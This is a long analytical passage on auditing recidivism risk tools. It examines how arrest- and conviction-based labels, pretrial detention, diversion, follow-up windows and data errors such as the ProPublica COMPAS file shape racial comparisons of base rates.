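*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed test of how well arrests for violent crime track offending. It used about 3.5 million incidents that police recorded in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender whom police had listed as Black or white. The researchers excluded cases that police had closed by exceptional means and calculated the share of the rest that ended in an arrest.

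| Offence | Arrest rate, Black offenders | Arrest rate, white offenders | Average gap within states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 67% | 73% | 2 points |
| Rape | 25% | 27% | 2 points |
| Robbery | 19% | 36% | 11 points |
| Aggravated assault | 44% | 62% | 6 points |
| Simple assault | 43% | 57% | 6 points |

Police arrested a smaller share of Black offenders than of white offenders for every offence, although the differences for murder and rape were small. Re-arrest may therefore miss a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white ones for assault and robbery, the opposite of the distortion for marijuana. A label that counts any new arrest combines both distortions, so its overall bias depends on how many arrests it contains for each type of offence.

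Geography accounts for much of the gap in arrest rates between Black and white offenders. In Memphis, 26% of recorded simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had 51% of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a white offender, so its low arrest rate pulled down the state's figure for Black offenders. Detroit had a similar effect in Michigan. Statewide arrest rates for simple assault ranged from under 35% in Arkansas to 82% in Vermont.

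An audit confined to Memphis might therefore find little racial label bias for assault, while an audit of the same tool across Tennessee would find a lot. This pattern does not hold in every state. In South Carolina, the ten-point gap appeared both in the main cities and outside them, and police agencies that dealt with a larger share of Black offenders tended to make fewer arrests per offence.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest that arrest rates in such places may be low because police put less effort into investigating assaults and robberies with Black victims, or because residents with good reason to distrust the police are less willing to help them. They cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data. Agencies may also record incidents differently, and some places require officers to make an arrest when they respond to domestic violence.

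The researchers then used regressions to control for weapons, injuries, the victim's relationship to the offender, and features of the police agency. The odds of an arrest for robbery were still 27% higher for white offenders, but for the two kinds of assault the difference shrank to 3% and 4%. Other features mattered more than race. For instance, the odds of an arrest for robbery were less than half as high if the robber was a stranger to the victim.

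Even these results depended on which incidents the model included. In simple assaults on Black victims, white offenders were less likely than Black offenders to be arrested, the reverse of the overall result. In an earlier study by Lantz and Wenger, the result also depended on which offenders were compared. Black offenders were less likely to be arrested overall, but when Black and white people committed an offence together, police were slightly more likely to arrest the Black offender. Comparing offenders within a single incident removes many differences between cases, such as location and seriousness.

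The 16-state figures are a poor national estimate. They omit the largest states and every offence that police never heard about. Some agencies may not have submitted incidents that ended without an arrest, which would make their arrest rates look too high. Most Hispanic people appear in the data as white.

On balance, violent arrests are a better basis than drug arrests for comparing Black and white people, but auditors can't assume they are racially neutral. Beck's national shares can match even when there are large local gaps, because those gaps can cancel out. "Violence" is also a broad category, and simple assault made up 77% of the incidents that Fogliato and colleagues studied. Even a racially neutral label could be inaccurate in other ways. Police made an arrest in only about a quarter of recorded rapes, so someone likely to commit another rape may look safer in the data than someone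 equally likely to commit another assault.

### From one offence to one person

Almost all of these figures describe single offences, whereas R describes a person. As with the ten burglaries in the first section, repeat offending raises the chance of at least one arrest, and it also changes the gap between groups. Suppose that every offence carries the same chance of arrest, a, and that the outcome of one offence has no effect on the next. Someone who commits n offences then has an arrest probability of

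r = 1 − (1 − a)^n.

The table applies this to two groups, one with a 10% chance of arrest per offence and the other with a 20% chance.

| Offences in the window | At least one arrest, if a = 10% | At least one arrest, if a = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | 65% | 89% |
| 30 | 96% | 99.9% |

The twofold gap per offence remains in full among people who offend once, but almost vanishes among those who offend thirty times, because nearly everyone in both groups gets caught. At ten offences the ratio has fallen to about 1.4, but the difference is 24 percentage points, larger than at one offence or at thirty. Fogliato and colleagues cite research finding that most offenders commit only a few crimes a year, so an auditor should not expect repeat offending to close the gap.

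Repeated offending also does little to narrow a gap in arrest risk when the risk per offence is tiny. If two people each use marijuana on 700 days in two years, one with an arrest risk of 1 in 10,000 on each of those days and the other with a risk of 3 in 10,000, their chances of at least one arrest are about 7% and 19%. The second person is still about 2.8 times as likely to be arrested, compared with three times for a single day's use.

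Reoffenders' chance of being arrested at least once can differ between groups even if police treat each offence alike. With a 10% chance of arrest per offence, a reoffender who commits five offences has a 41% chance of at least one arrest, while one who commits ten has a 65% chance. R would therefore miss a larger share of reoffenders in a group whose members reoffend less often.

The independence assumption is probably wrong. Some people are much better than others at avoiding arrest, and Fogliato and colleagues point to research on a small group who commit more than 100 crimes a year with a low risk of arrest for each. If half of a group has a 2% chance of arrest per offence and the other half has an 18% chance, the average is still 10%, but after thirty offences each, only 73% of the group will have been arrested at least once, compared with 96% if everyone had a 10% chance. An arrest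 can also change the chance of later arrests, either by putting the person in custody, where they can commit fewer new offences, or by making them a familiar suspect.

### Arrests of people who did nothing

Wrongful arrests are the least measured of these errors. The incident data that Fogliato and colleagues used don't identify them, and a victim survey can't show whether police arrested the right person.

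Even a few wrongful arrests could affect a comparison between groups. Suppose two groups of 100 people each contain 40 reoffenders, and police arrest 30 of the 40 in both. Among the 60 people in each group who did not reoffend, police wrongly arrest one in the first group and six in the second. The re-arrest rates are then 31% and 36%, although the groups reoffended at the same rate. The risk of a wrongful arrest presumably rises with the number of times police stop someone, so it may be greatest in the neighbourhoods where officers also find the most drugs. How prosecutors handle a case offers an imperfect clue to whether the arrest was a mistake.

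### What an auditor can check locally

The offence mix is the easiest thing to check, because the records used to build R normally list the offence behind each new arrest. An auditor can divide these offences into those that victims report and those that police find themselves, then count the people in each racial group who were re-arrested only for the second kind. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group and 40 of 100 in another have a new arrest, but 12 in the first group and 3 in the second have arrests only for drugs or drink-driving. Without those arrests, the rates are 38% and 37%. This would show that the gap depended almost entirely on the arrests that have been the least reliable measure of offending. It would not prove that policing created the gap, since those people may well have committed the offences.

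The auditor should next check clearance rates by offence, year and police agency. If they differ sharply between agencies, as in Memphis and Nashville, the auditor should compare racial groups within each agency's area before pooling the areas. Clearance rates differ from arrest rates because one arrest can clear several offences and police close some cases without any arrest. The FBI counted 508,840 cleared violent offences in 2025 but estimated 413,991 arrests for violence. In the data that Fogliato and colleagues started from, police cleared about 20% of rapes and 14% of simple assaults without an arrest (by "exceptional means"), mostly because prosecutors declined the case or the victim did not cooperate.

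Local clearance rates for each racial group are harder to obtain because police often do not know who committed an unsolved crime. But victims of robbery and assault have usually seen the offender, so an auditor with access to incident reports can make a local version of Beck's comparison by comparing victims' descriptions with the people police arrested. This comparison leaves out unreported offences.

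The auditor has to use surveys for those, but surveys rarely provide figures for small enough areas. *Criminal victimization statistics for the 22 largest U.S. states now available* (2025), a Bureau of Justice Statistics notice, announced estimates of reported and unreported crime in those states for 2020 to 2022. Another notice from the Bureau, *Now available* (2025), introduced national figures on reporting to police by type of crime and by where victims live. An auditor in Broward County could use these to estimate how much crime in Florida goes unreported, but not whether victims in one Fort Lauderdale neighbourhood call the police more often than victims in the next.

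## Checking what separates an arrest from a conviction

Whether reconviction is a better label than re-arrest depends on why some arrests don't lead to conviction, and on whether this happens more often for one group than for another.

A large share of charged cases end without a conviction. In *Understanding the Impact of Racial and Ethnic Disparities from Arrest to Sentencing*, Kotlaja, Jensen and colleagues (2026) traced the outcomes of 11,111 San Francisco jail bookings from 2015 to 2023. Prosecutors had filed charges in every case, but only 51% ended in a conviction, while 27% went to diversion and 22% ended with neither.

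### From the charging decision to the verdict

A prosecutor first decides whether to file charges, based on both the evidence and office policy. Kutateladze and Andiloro (2014), in *Prosecution and Racial Justice in New York County*, studied 222,542 cases that ended in Manhattan in 2010 and 2011. The district attorney prosecuted 94% of the felonies and 96% of the misdemeanours that police brought, with no marked racial difference. In an office like this, most weak arrests drop out only after charges are filed.

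A 2022 California law requires prosecutors to adopt race-blind charging. Law360, a legal news service, reported that San Francisco's district attorney could not start without an extra $1.4 million. Even where offices comply, hiding a suspect's race cannot remove differences in the evidence police collected.

Prosecutors and judges can still dismiss a case after filing. In Manhattan, 36% of the felonies in the study and 18% of the misdemeanours ended this way. The main reason for felonies was that prosecutors could not establish the facts that the law requires them to prove. For misdemeanours it was delay, which is not evidence of innocence. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank critical of New York's newer rules on sharing evidence with the defence, argues that courts have dismissed thousands of viable cases because prosecutors could not meet the time limits. If it is right, C would record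 fewer reoffenders under the newer rules even if people reoffended at the same rate.

Diversion often sends people to treatment for addiction or mental illness. If they complete the programme, the court dismisses the case and C stays at 0, although many of them presumably did offend. Eligibility often depends on having few or no previous convictions. Justice System Partners' *When Disparities Compound* points out that such rules exclude people whom police have watched more heavily. In San Francisco, Black defendants had 14% lower odds of diversion than white defendants, after adjustment for charges and other case characteristics.

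Most of the remaining cases end in a plea bargain. Defendants may accept an offer because the evidence against them is strong, but also because they fear a long sentence or want to get out of jail. In Manhattan, the district attorney's guidelines recommended harsher offers for people with previous arrests, so an old arrest that didn't lead to a conviction could still affect how a new case ended. Defendants with private lawyers had better outcomes at nearly every stage than those with public defenders or court-appointed lawyers, although people who can afford a lawyer may also differ in other ways.

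Few cases reach trial, so for most people with C = 1 no court has tested the evidence in full.

### Racial differences in the conviction probability

In California between 2006 and 2018, police arrested Black people for resisting arrest at 3.8 times the white rate, and courts convicted them of it at 3.2 times the white rate, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Fact Sheet No.001* (2024). An arrest of a Black person was therefore about 16% less likely to end in a conviction for that offence than an arrest of a white person (3.2 / 3.8 = 0.84). The table gives the same ratio for gun possession, from *Fact Sheet No.002* (2024), and for San Francisco in 2013, from BI's *San Francisco Justice Reinvestment Initiative*, an analysis for the city's Reentry Council.

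| Place and offence | Arrest rate, Black ÷ white | Conviction rate, Black ÷ white | Convictions per arrest, Black ÷ white |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, resisting arrest | 3.8 | 3.2 | 0.84 |
| California, gun possession | 12.3 | 11.0 | 0.89 |
| San Francisco, all offences | 7.1 | 10.3 | 1.45 |

The figures are only a rough guide to k, because some people plead guilty to a different offence from the one on the arrest record, which still makes C = 1, and some convictions in 2013 came from arrests in earlier years. But the figures do show that the difference can be in either direction.

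The lower conviction rates in the first two rows may mean that police arrest Black people on weaker evidence, as *Arrested but Not Prosecuted*, a preprint on California's Racial Justice Act, argues. In virtually every county, arrests of Black and Hispanic people were less likely to go to court than arrests of white people, although the size of the gap varied enormously. For gun possession, prosecutors prosecuted Black people at 11.0 times the white rate and courts convicted them at the same ratio, so the gap in convictions also seems to arise when prosecutors decide whether to file charges. For marijuana cultivation and possession for sale after legalisation, *Fact Sheet No.003* (2024) gives ratios of 5.5 for arrests and 4.1 for prosecutions.

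If weak arrests explain these gaps, reconviction is the better label for such offences because it excludes some people whom police should not have arrested. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai treat a lower rate of convictions per arrest as a sign of biased arrests, even if the courts are fair. If the courts are also biased against Black defendants, the arrests must be weaker than the conviction figures suggest.

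This inference can be wrong because some true accusations are much harder to prove than others. Suppose police apply the same standard of evidence to two groups. In the first group, most arrests are for shoplifting caught on camera, and 90% lead to a conviction. In the second, most are for assaults with reluctant witnesses, and only 50% lead to a conviction. The second group has the lower k, but C misses more of its reoffenders. Comparing arrests for the same offence reduces this problem, though witnesses may still be more willing to testify in some cases than in others.

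In Manhattan, after adjustment for charges, prior record and other factors, 22% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants had their cases dismissed. The main reason for felony dismissals in every racial group was failure to establish the elements of the crime. That could happen because police made an arrest on weak evidence, or because the victim of a real robbery stopped answering the prosecutor's calls.

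Westword, a Denver news outlet, reported similar results from a University of Denver study. Denver prosecutors dismissed Black defendants' cases much more often than white defendants' cases, and dismissed Hispanic and white defendants' cases at similar rates. The researchers warned against reading this as an advantage for Black defendants. Prosecutors had accepted these cases before dismissing them, so they may have been pursuing weak cases against Black defendants that they would have declined against others.

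Kotlaja and colleagues suggest another explanation for San Francisco, where Black defendants had 8% lower odds of conviction than white defendants among those not diverted. Weaker cases against white people may have left the system earlier, so that only the stronger ones remained. Diversion alone does not account for the difference, since the adjusted figures imply conviction rates of about 43% for Black defendants and 46% for white defendants even when diverted people are included. But police may also have given more white people citations instead of taking them to jail, and the study would have missed those people.

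How conditional dismissals are counted also affects the comparison. In Manhattan misdemeanours, 15% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants had their cases dismissed, but these figures exclude adjournments in contemplation of dismissal, under which a case ends after 6 to 12 months if the person has no further arrest. Kutateladze and Andiloro put these adjournments at 40% for white defendants and 23% for Black defendants. These are probably shares of dismissals rather than of cases, because such adjournments ended only 5% of all cases. If so, including them brings the dismissal rate to about 19% in both groups. An auditor would count everyone whose case ended in either kind of dismissal as C = 0.

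### When records raise the chance of conviction

San Francisco's figures for 2013 imply that arrests of Black people led to convictions much more often than arrests of white people. A study from the same period, *An Analysis of Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Case Dispositions* (MacDonald and Raphael, 2017), combined prosecutors' files with jail records and state criminal histories. According to a news report, *To Avoid Bias, Prosecutors Try Hiding a Suspect’s Race When Filing Charges*, the study similarly found that Black suspects were less likely than white suspects to have their cases dropped or dismissed. It attributed this mainly to factors other than bias, including Black suspects having more previous arrests, convictions and open cases.

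MacDonald and Raphael's *Effect of scaling back punishment on racial and ethnic disparities* (2020) divided the city's racial gap in outcomes into parts associated with the offence, criminal history, current supervision and pretrial detention, plus an unexplained remainder. These case characteristics accounted for nearly all of the gap. After California voters reduced some drug and property felonies to misdemeanours in late 2014, racial gaps in convictions narrowed because a person's record, supervision status and detention had less influence on the outcome.

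Adjusting for criminal history helps show whether prosecutors treat similar defendants alike, but it can hide a problem with the label. Suppose police arrest two men for the same theft on equally good evidence. The prosecutor drops the case against the one with a clean record and convicts the one on probation. Both men reoffended, but C marks only the second. If people in one racial group are more likely to have a record, C will capture a larger share of that group's reoffending, even if the prosecutor never considers race. An auditor should therefore start with the unadjusted conviction probability in each group and use the adjusted figures to help explain it.

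This may also account for some of the disagreement among the studies of San Francisco, all of which could be right. The earlier studies found higher unadjusted conviction rates for Black people. Kotlaja and colleagues looked at later years and included only people whom prosecutors had charged, and they found slightly lower odds of conviction for Black people after adjustment.

The direction can also change with the seriousness of the case. Kotlaja and colleagues analysed misdemeanours and felonies from separate courts in New Orleans, and their models predicted the following conviction rates for typical defendants.

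| Court | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal court (misdemeanours) | 65.1% | 67.6% |
| District court (mainly felonies) | 79.8% | 76.6% |

The researchers suggest that tourists' minor offences may explain the municipal court's results. They excluded 43% of the district court's cases because of missing data. They also had no reliable measure of criminal history, so the felony gap may partly reflect differences in defendants' records. Even so, an auditor who used one conviction probability for each racial group would miss two differences that partly cancel each other out.

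*A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) found similar charging rates for Black and white people in one jurisdiction, both before and after adjustment. The earlier studies it reviews had mixed results, which may reflect differences in place, period and method.

Who runs the court system may also matter. Amaral et al. studied Philadelphia, where Larry Krasner, a reformist district attorney elected in 2017, introduced more lenient policies at two stages. Such changes could lower k for everyone without changing the racial gap. In California, *Arrested but Not Prosecuted* found that the racial gap was almost the same under successive district attorneys in the same county. *Race and Ethnicity in the Courtroom Workgroup* (Bowman, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) found that racially diverse courtroom teams in Florida were generally less punitive in felony cases, with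 different patterns for Black and Hispanic defendants. Lighter sentences would not change C, so this is weaker evidence about k.

Plea bargaining adds to these differences. *Explaining Racial Disparities in Outcomes Among Clients*, which used records from San Francisco's public defender, found that Black and Latino defendants were more likely to plead guilty and that defendants of colour were less likely to have felony charges reduced. The extra guilty pleas could raise k. The difference in charge reductions would affect the label only if an auditor counts felony convictions alone.

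*Plea Bargains as Drivers of Incarceration-Related Health Outcomes*, a 2025 review, describes research by Carlos Berdejó that found racial disparities in plea bargaining only among defendants with no criminal history or with lower-level charges. People in a recidivism audit already have at least one arrest, and many have convictions. Studies of all defendants may therefore overstate the disparity an auditor should expect.

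### What pretrial detention adds

A judge usually decides soon after an arrest whether to detain or release the person while the case continues. Simply comparing the conviction rates of detained and released people can mislead, because judges may detain people when the case against them is stronger.

In *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2016) used the nearly random assignment of cases to bail judges to estimate how detention affects conviction. Some judges detain people more often than others. If chance decides who gets a strict judge, the evidence should be equally strong, on average, in strict and lenient judges' cases, so a difference in conviction rates can reveal the effect of detention. They found that detention significantly increased the chance of conviction, mainly by increasing guilty pleas.

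They argue that detention weakens a defendant's bargaining position. For example, a prosecutor might offer a sentence of time served to a woman who has spent twenty days in jail on a petty theft charge. She can plead guilty and go home, or stay in jail to contest the charge. If she were already at home, she could wait to see whether the witness turned up. C may therefore differ between the two situations even though the evidence is the same.

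The pressure to plead guilty is especially strong in minor cases, where the wait for a trial may be longer than any likely sentence. *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* (Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson, 2017) examines hundreds of thousands of misdemeanour cases in Harris County, Texas. Detained defendants were more likely to plead guilty than similar released defendants. The difference remained after controls for initial bail amount, offence, demographics and criminal history, and a separate analysis based on the timing of cases supported a causal effect. Analyses with fewer controls exaggerated the harm of detention, so an auditor should not attribute the whole difference between detained and released people to custody.

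Harris County later changed its rules to favour release for most low-level charges. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that supports bail reform, reported that releases within 24 hours rose by 13%, while convictions and guilty pleas each fell by 15%. The fall in convictions fits the earlier research, but it seems too large for early release alone to explain. If the county had started with equal numbers of early releases and convictions, each extra release would have had to prevent more than one conviction. Other changes in how the county handled misdemeanours, or shorter stays for people released after the first day, may have contributed.

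In San Francisco, among people who were not diverted, about 69% of those detained and 71% of those released were convicted. The similar rates do not rule out an effect of custody, because Kotlaja and colleagues counted any stay longer than zero days as detention. Their detained group therefore combines people who spent one night in jail, and had little reason to plead guilty to get out, with people who spent two months there.

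Black defendants are more likely to face this pressure. In the same study, they had 41% higher odds of detention than white defendants after adjustment. In New Orleans, the predicted detention rate for a typical defendant was 81% for Black people and 73% for white people at the same assessed risk. In Manhattan, the unadjusted detention rates for misdemeanour defendants were 22% for Black people and 10% for white people, but the adjusted difference across all cases was five percentage points.

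An auditor can estimate how much detention adds to the racial gap in k by multiplying the racial gap in detention by the effect of detention on conviction. If custody raised the chance of conviction by 20 percentage points, New Orleans's detention gap of about eight points would add roughly 1.5 points to the gap in k, about half of the felony gap there. The actual effect in New Orleans is unknown, and the researchers could not link the detention and court records. The same calculation for Manhattan gives one point. Detention can therefore bias C without being the main source of the difference between groups.

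### How a risk score can help to confirm itself

A risk tool can influence who stays in jail. New Orleans uses the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk tool, to recommend whom judges should release. After adjusting for race, sex, age and the pandemic period, Kotlaja and colleagues found that each step up the tool's five-level scale was associated with 27% higher odds of detention. This implies that the odds at the highest level were about 2.6 times those at the lowest.

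A high score can help to produce a conviction if it leads to detention and detention leads to a guilty plea. The original case should not count towards C, because that offence happened before the score. The circular effect arises when police arrest the person again within the follow-up window. The tool may give a similar score the second time, since it uses much of the same criminal history, or the judge may see the earlier score in the file. If the judge detains the person and they plead guilty despite weak evidence, the audit counts the original high score as a correct prediction. Someone with a low score and equally weak evidence may be released and later have the case dropped.

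Suppose police re-arrest 100 people the tool flagged and 100 it did not, with equally strong evidence against both groups. Judges detain 80 of the flagged people and 40 of the unflagged people. If 70% of detained people and 50% of released people are convicted, courts convict 66 flagged people and 58 unflagged people. The tool then appears to distinguish between the groups, even though the evidence against them was equally strong.

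The difference of eight people is the gap in detention (40 percentage points) multiplied by the effect of detention (20 points). The score can make less difference in a city that detains nearly everyone. If New Orleans judges detained 70% of people at the lowest risk level, and the odds of detention were 2.6 times as high at the highest level, they would detain about 86% of people at that level. With the same assumed effect of detention, the gap in conviction rates would be only about three points. Even that may overstate the score's influence, because judges can see a long criminal record without a risk tool and might detain the same people anyway.

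A criminal record can create a similar effect without any detention. Previous arrests and convictions raise scores on many tools, and they can also make a prosecutor less willing to drop a case or offer diversion. Flagged people may then be more likely to be convicted than others arrested on the same evidence. The new conviction adds to their record, which can raise their next score.

Detention can also make a tool look less accurate by preventing crimes the tool predicted. Dobbie and colleagues found that detention reduced crime before trial. If a judge detains a flagged man who would otherwise have committed a burglary, both R and C may remain 0, and the audit will count a false positive. The evidence on crime after release is mixed. Dobbie and colleagues found no detectable effect on future crime, while Heaton and colleagues found an increase among misdemeanour defendants. If detention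 did increase reoffending, a high score would look more accurate under either label.

An auditor with jail records can look for an effect of custody on convictions. Among people with a new arrest, the auditor can compare the conviction rates of flagged and unflagged people with similar offences and records. The auditor can then repeat the comparison separately for people judges detained and people they released. If most of the difference in conviction rates disappears within each group, detention may have helped to create it. The comparison cannot prove this, because judges may also have detained the people with the strongest cases against them.

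### Guilty pleas by innocent people

Some innocent people plead guilty because it gets them out of jail sooner than fighting the charge. Heaton and colleagues warn that misdemeanour detention could cause many wrongful convictions of this kind, and the 2025 review of plea bargaining reports that Black defendants are more likely than white defendants to agree to false guilty pleas. The number of these convictions is hard to establish because courts rarely re-examine minor cases.

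In the previous section's example, police arrested 30 reoffenders in each of two groups, and wrongful arrests raised the totals to 31 and 36. Suppose courts convict 20 of the 30 reoffenders in each group. If everyone wrongly arrested goes free, the count under C is 20 in both groups and the false difference disappears. If half of them plead guilty, the counts under C average 20.5 and 23. The second group's rate is then 12% higher than the first's under C, compared with 16% under R, so most of the relative error remains.

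## Building both labels from the same records

The auditor now has a list of people with scores, a file of their arrests and a file of the court outcomes of those arrests. To turn these files into two columns of zeros and ones, the auditor has to make several small decisions, some of which can change a comparison between groups as much as the choice between R and C. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *2018 Update on Prisoner Recidivism* (2018) lists three things that every measure of recidivism needs: a starting event, a measure of failure and a follow-up period.

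Pennsylvania's legal definition of recidivism covers all three. The state's sentencing commission built a risk tool for judges and chose convictions over arrests for its label, partly to reduce the tool's racial impact. The Pennsylvania Code's *Preliminary provisions* defines recidivism as a re-arrest in Pennsylvania for a felony or misdemeanour that results in a conviction. The re-arrest must come within three years of release from confinement, or of sentencing if the person serves the sentence in the community. This definition appears to describe C, but it leaves some questions open for an auditor who tries to code it.

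### Starting and stopping the clock

Pennsylvania needs two starting events because some people go to prison and others do not. If the auditor started everyone's three-year follow-up at sentencing, a woman who spent two years in prison would have only one year in which to reoffend, and she would look safer than she was. A pretrial audit usually starts at the assessment, when many people are still in jail. In the Broward County data, 69% of defendants took the COMPAS survey on the day they entered jail or the day after.

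People also go back into custody during the window. A man who spends eight months of a two-year window in jail has only sixteen months at liberty. If one group spends more time in custody and the auditor ignores this, that group's base rate will be too low. The auditor can extend each person's window until they have had two full years at liberty, or leave out people who have not had that long, provided the same rule applies to people with and without a new arrest.

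The length of the follow-up window can change which group has the higher base rate. *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 24 States in 2008* (Antenangeli and Durose, 2021) followed a sample representing about 409,300 people for ten years. After one year, 44.2% of Hispanic people and 39.6% of white people had been re-arrested. After five years the rates were almost equal, and after ten the white rate was higher, at 80.2% compared with 78.9%.

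### Dating a conviction

A conviction has at least three dates: the offence, the arrest and the court's decision. Suppose a woman leaves prison on 1 March 2022 and steals a car in January 2024. Police arrest her that April, and she pleads guilty in November. With a two-year window, C is 1 if the auditor uses the offence date and 0 if the auditor uses the arrest or court date.

Court dates cause a second error when the offence happened before release. If a man leaves prison in 2022 and a court convicts him in 2023 of a burglary he committed in 2020, the court date puts the conviction inside the window, although he may not have offended since his release. An arrest on an old warrant creates the same problem for R. Using the offence date avoids both errors when the files contain it.

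The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Recidivism Patterns Explorer*, an online tool for its national studies, dates reconvictions by arrest, counting a person as reconvicted if an arrest during the follow-up period led to a conviction. Pennsylvania's rule seems to work the same way, since it puts the three-year limit on the re-arrest and sets no deadline for the conviction. Using the arrest date for both labels ensures that everyone with C = 1 also has R = 1, so any difference between the two audits must come from arrests that did not lead to a conviction. If the auditor dated R by arrest and C by court decision, some people would have a conviction during the follow-up period but no arrest.

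The drawback is having to wait for the courts to decide each case. If the data end on the day the window closes, coding pending cases as C = 0 treats them as if they had ended without a conviction. This could bias a comparison between groups if one group's cases take longer, for instance because more of them are serious felonies. A better rule is to give every arrest the same time to reach a result, perhaps a year, and to report how many cases in each group were still open after that time.

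Missing court records need similar care. Antenangeli and Durose had no usable court data for Alabama and Louisiana, so they left both states out of the conviction figures. Otherwise, everyone released in those states would have appeared to have no new conviction.

In their figures, the share of people with a new conviction after one year was 57% of the share with a new arrest. After ten years, it was 84%. The Bureau dates each conviction by the arrest that led to it, so this rise and the similar one among people released in 2012 probably reflect repeated arrests rather than slow courts. An auditor should therefore not apply a conviction probability from a ten-year study to a two-year window.

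### Deciding which events count

Pennsylvania counts arrests for felonies and misdemeanours, but its definition of a conviction sets no minimum grade. If police arrest a man for a misdemeanour and he pleads guilty to a summary offence, the lowest grade in the state, his arrest counts, but it is unclear whether his conviction does. Two careful auditors could therefore code him differently.

Pennsylvania does not count technical violations of supervision, but the Bureau's national studies include arrests for them. Including them made little difference to R over ten years because nearly everyone arrested for a technical violation was also arrested for something else. The share of people with a new arrest was 81.9% with these violations and 80.5% without them. The difference could be larger over one or two years, when people have had less time to be arrested for something else.

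Pennsylvania also leaves out charges in other states and in federal courts. *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 34 States in 2012* (Bureau of Justice Statistics, 2021) found that within five years of release, 11% of people were arrested outside the state that released them. Among people released in 2005, the share ranged from 6% in one state to 26% in another (Bureau of Justice Statistics, 2015). Some of these people will also have been arrested in the state that released them, so a file limited to one state misses fewer recidivists than these figures suggest. ProPublica's file was narrower still, because the reporters searched the records of a single county and would have missed an arrest in Miami, one county to the south.

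Pennsylvania's definition counts a person as convicted once an authorised diversion programme accepts them, even if they later complete it and the court never enters a verdict. Most auditors would code the same person as C = 0. In the San Francisco study by Kotlaja and colleagues, counting all diversion as conviction would raise the conviction rate from 51% to 78%. It would also change the racial comparison, because white defendants there were more likely to get diversion. Pennsylvania's choice is defensible, since many people in diversion did commit the offence, but its "convictions" are not comparable with those in a state that codes diversion as a dismissal.

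### How far the base rate moves

Researchers applied three labels to the 2008 release group. The figures below are the percentages of people with each event after two years and after ten.

| | All | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest, 2 years | 58.0 | 54.8 | 61.4 | 57.8 |
| New conviction, 2 years | 38.4 | 36.4 | 42.2 | 36.1 |
| Return to prison, 2 years | 42.8 | 40.0 | 44.2 | 45.0 |
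| New arrest, 10 years | 81.9 | 80.2 | 85.6 | 78.9 |
| New conviction, 10 years | 68.8 | 67.9 | 72.7 | 64.5 |
| Return to prison, 10 years | 60.7 | 58.7 | 63.4 | 60.0 |

At two years, using conviction instead of arrest as the label lowers the overall base rate by about 20 percentage points. Black people have a higher rate than white people under every label, by 12% for arrests, 16% for convictions and 11% for returns to prison. The label matters more for Hispanic people, who were more likely than white people to have a new arrest or return to prison, but showed no significant difference in convictions. An auditor comparing Hispanic and white people could therefore report equal or unequal base rates for the same population, depending on the label.

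A parole board can send someone back to prison for a technical violation without a new conviction, so return to prison is not simply a stricter version of conviction. This helps explain why, for the first three years, more people had returned to prison than had an arrest that led to a conviction. Part of the difference may also come from coverage, since the arrest figures describe 24 states, the conviction figures 22 and the prison figures 18.

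Of the people released in 2012, the latest group the Bureau has studied, 46% returned to prison within five years, which is lower than the arrest and conviction rates already given. The Council on Criminal Justice's *New National Recidivism Report* warns against comparing five-year arrest rates of over 70% with three-year reimprisonment rates of under 40%, because both the label and the follow-up period differ. It adds that the recent fall in returns to prison may reflect changes in how agencies respond to violations as well as changes in people's behavior.

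Base rates also differ widely between populations even when the label is the same. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2021) reports that 49.3% of 25,431 federal offenders who left prison or started probation in 2005 were re-arrested within eight years. Among state prisoners released in 2008, the eight-year re-arrest rate was 80.2%. Das and Butts report a rate of just over a third for federal probationers. An auditor who uses a base rate from a national report needs to check that it describes similar people.

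### An error in ProPublica's file

Even with a clear definition, an auditor can keep the wrong people in the data. ProPublica wanted a file of people it could follow for two years. Its records ended on 1 April 2016, so the file should have excluded anyone assessed after 1 April 2014. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, the economist Matias Barenstein plotted the assessment dates and found that the file included 998 people assessed after that date, all of whom had a new arrest.

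The reporters kept anyone with two years of follow-up or a new arrest within two years. A man assessed in October 2014 stayed in the file only if police arrested him again. Removing the 998 people leaves 6,216 of the original 7,214 and changes some measures much more than others.

| | Original file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, everyone | 45% | 36% |
| Base rate, Black / white | 51% / 39% | 43% / 30% |
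| PPV, Black / white | 63% / 59% | 55% / 49% |
| FPR, Black / white | 44.8% / 23.5% | 44.8% / 23.5% |

The FPR cannot change, because it depends only on people with label 0 and the correction removes none of them. The FNR barely changes, since COMPAS had flagged 62% of the extra recidivists and 63% of the others. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. The correction weakens Northpointe's defence a little more, because that defence rested on PPV. PPV falls for both groups, and the gap between them widens from about four points to six. Neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues noticed the problem when they reanalysed the data, so the arrest rates in their replies are also too high.

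A person's label must not affect whether they stay in the sample. An auditor can check this as Barenstein did, by plotting starting dates separately for people with label 1 and label 0. The two plots should cover the same period. His plots also showed an unexplained drop in assessments in June and July 2013, which was already in the county's data.

### Reusing a file without its context

*It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) criticizes how computer scientists use ProPublica's dataset. Many papers on algorithmic fairness treat it as a benchmark, a standard dataset on which a new method is expected to outperform older ones. Researchers copy both the data and the prediction task from earlier papers, and may never ask whether re-arrest is a good measure of reoffending or whether two years is the right follow-up period.

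Bao and colleagues point out that an arrest after a pretrial case closes should lead to a new assessment with a new prediction period, but ProPublica's label counts it as an outcome of the original score. They also describe papers that treat a high-risk score as desirable, apparently because the dataset codes a new arrest as the "positive" class. Their evidence is mostly their own experience as researchers and reviewers, and they do not count how many papers make each mistake. But their explanation is plausible, because a reviewer may ask for another experiment with less than a week to run it, and a free dataset that includes race is an easy choice.

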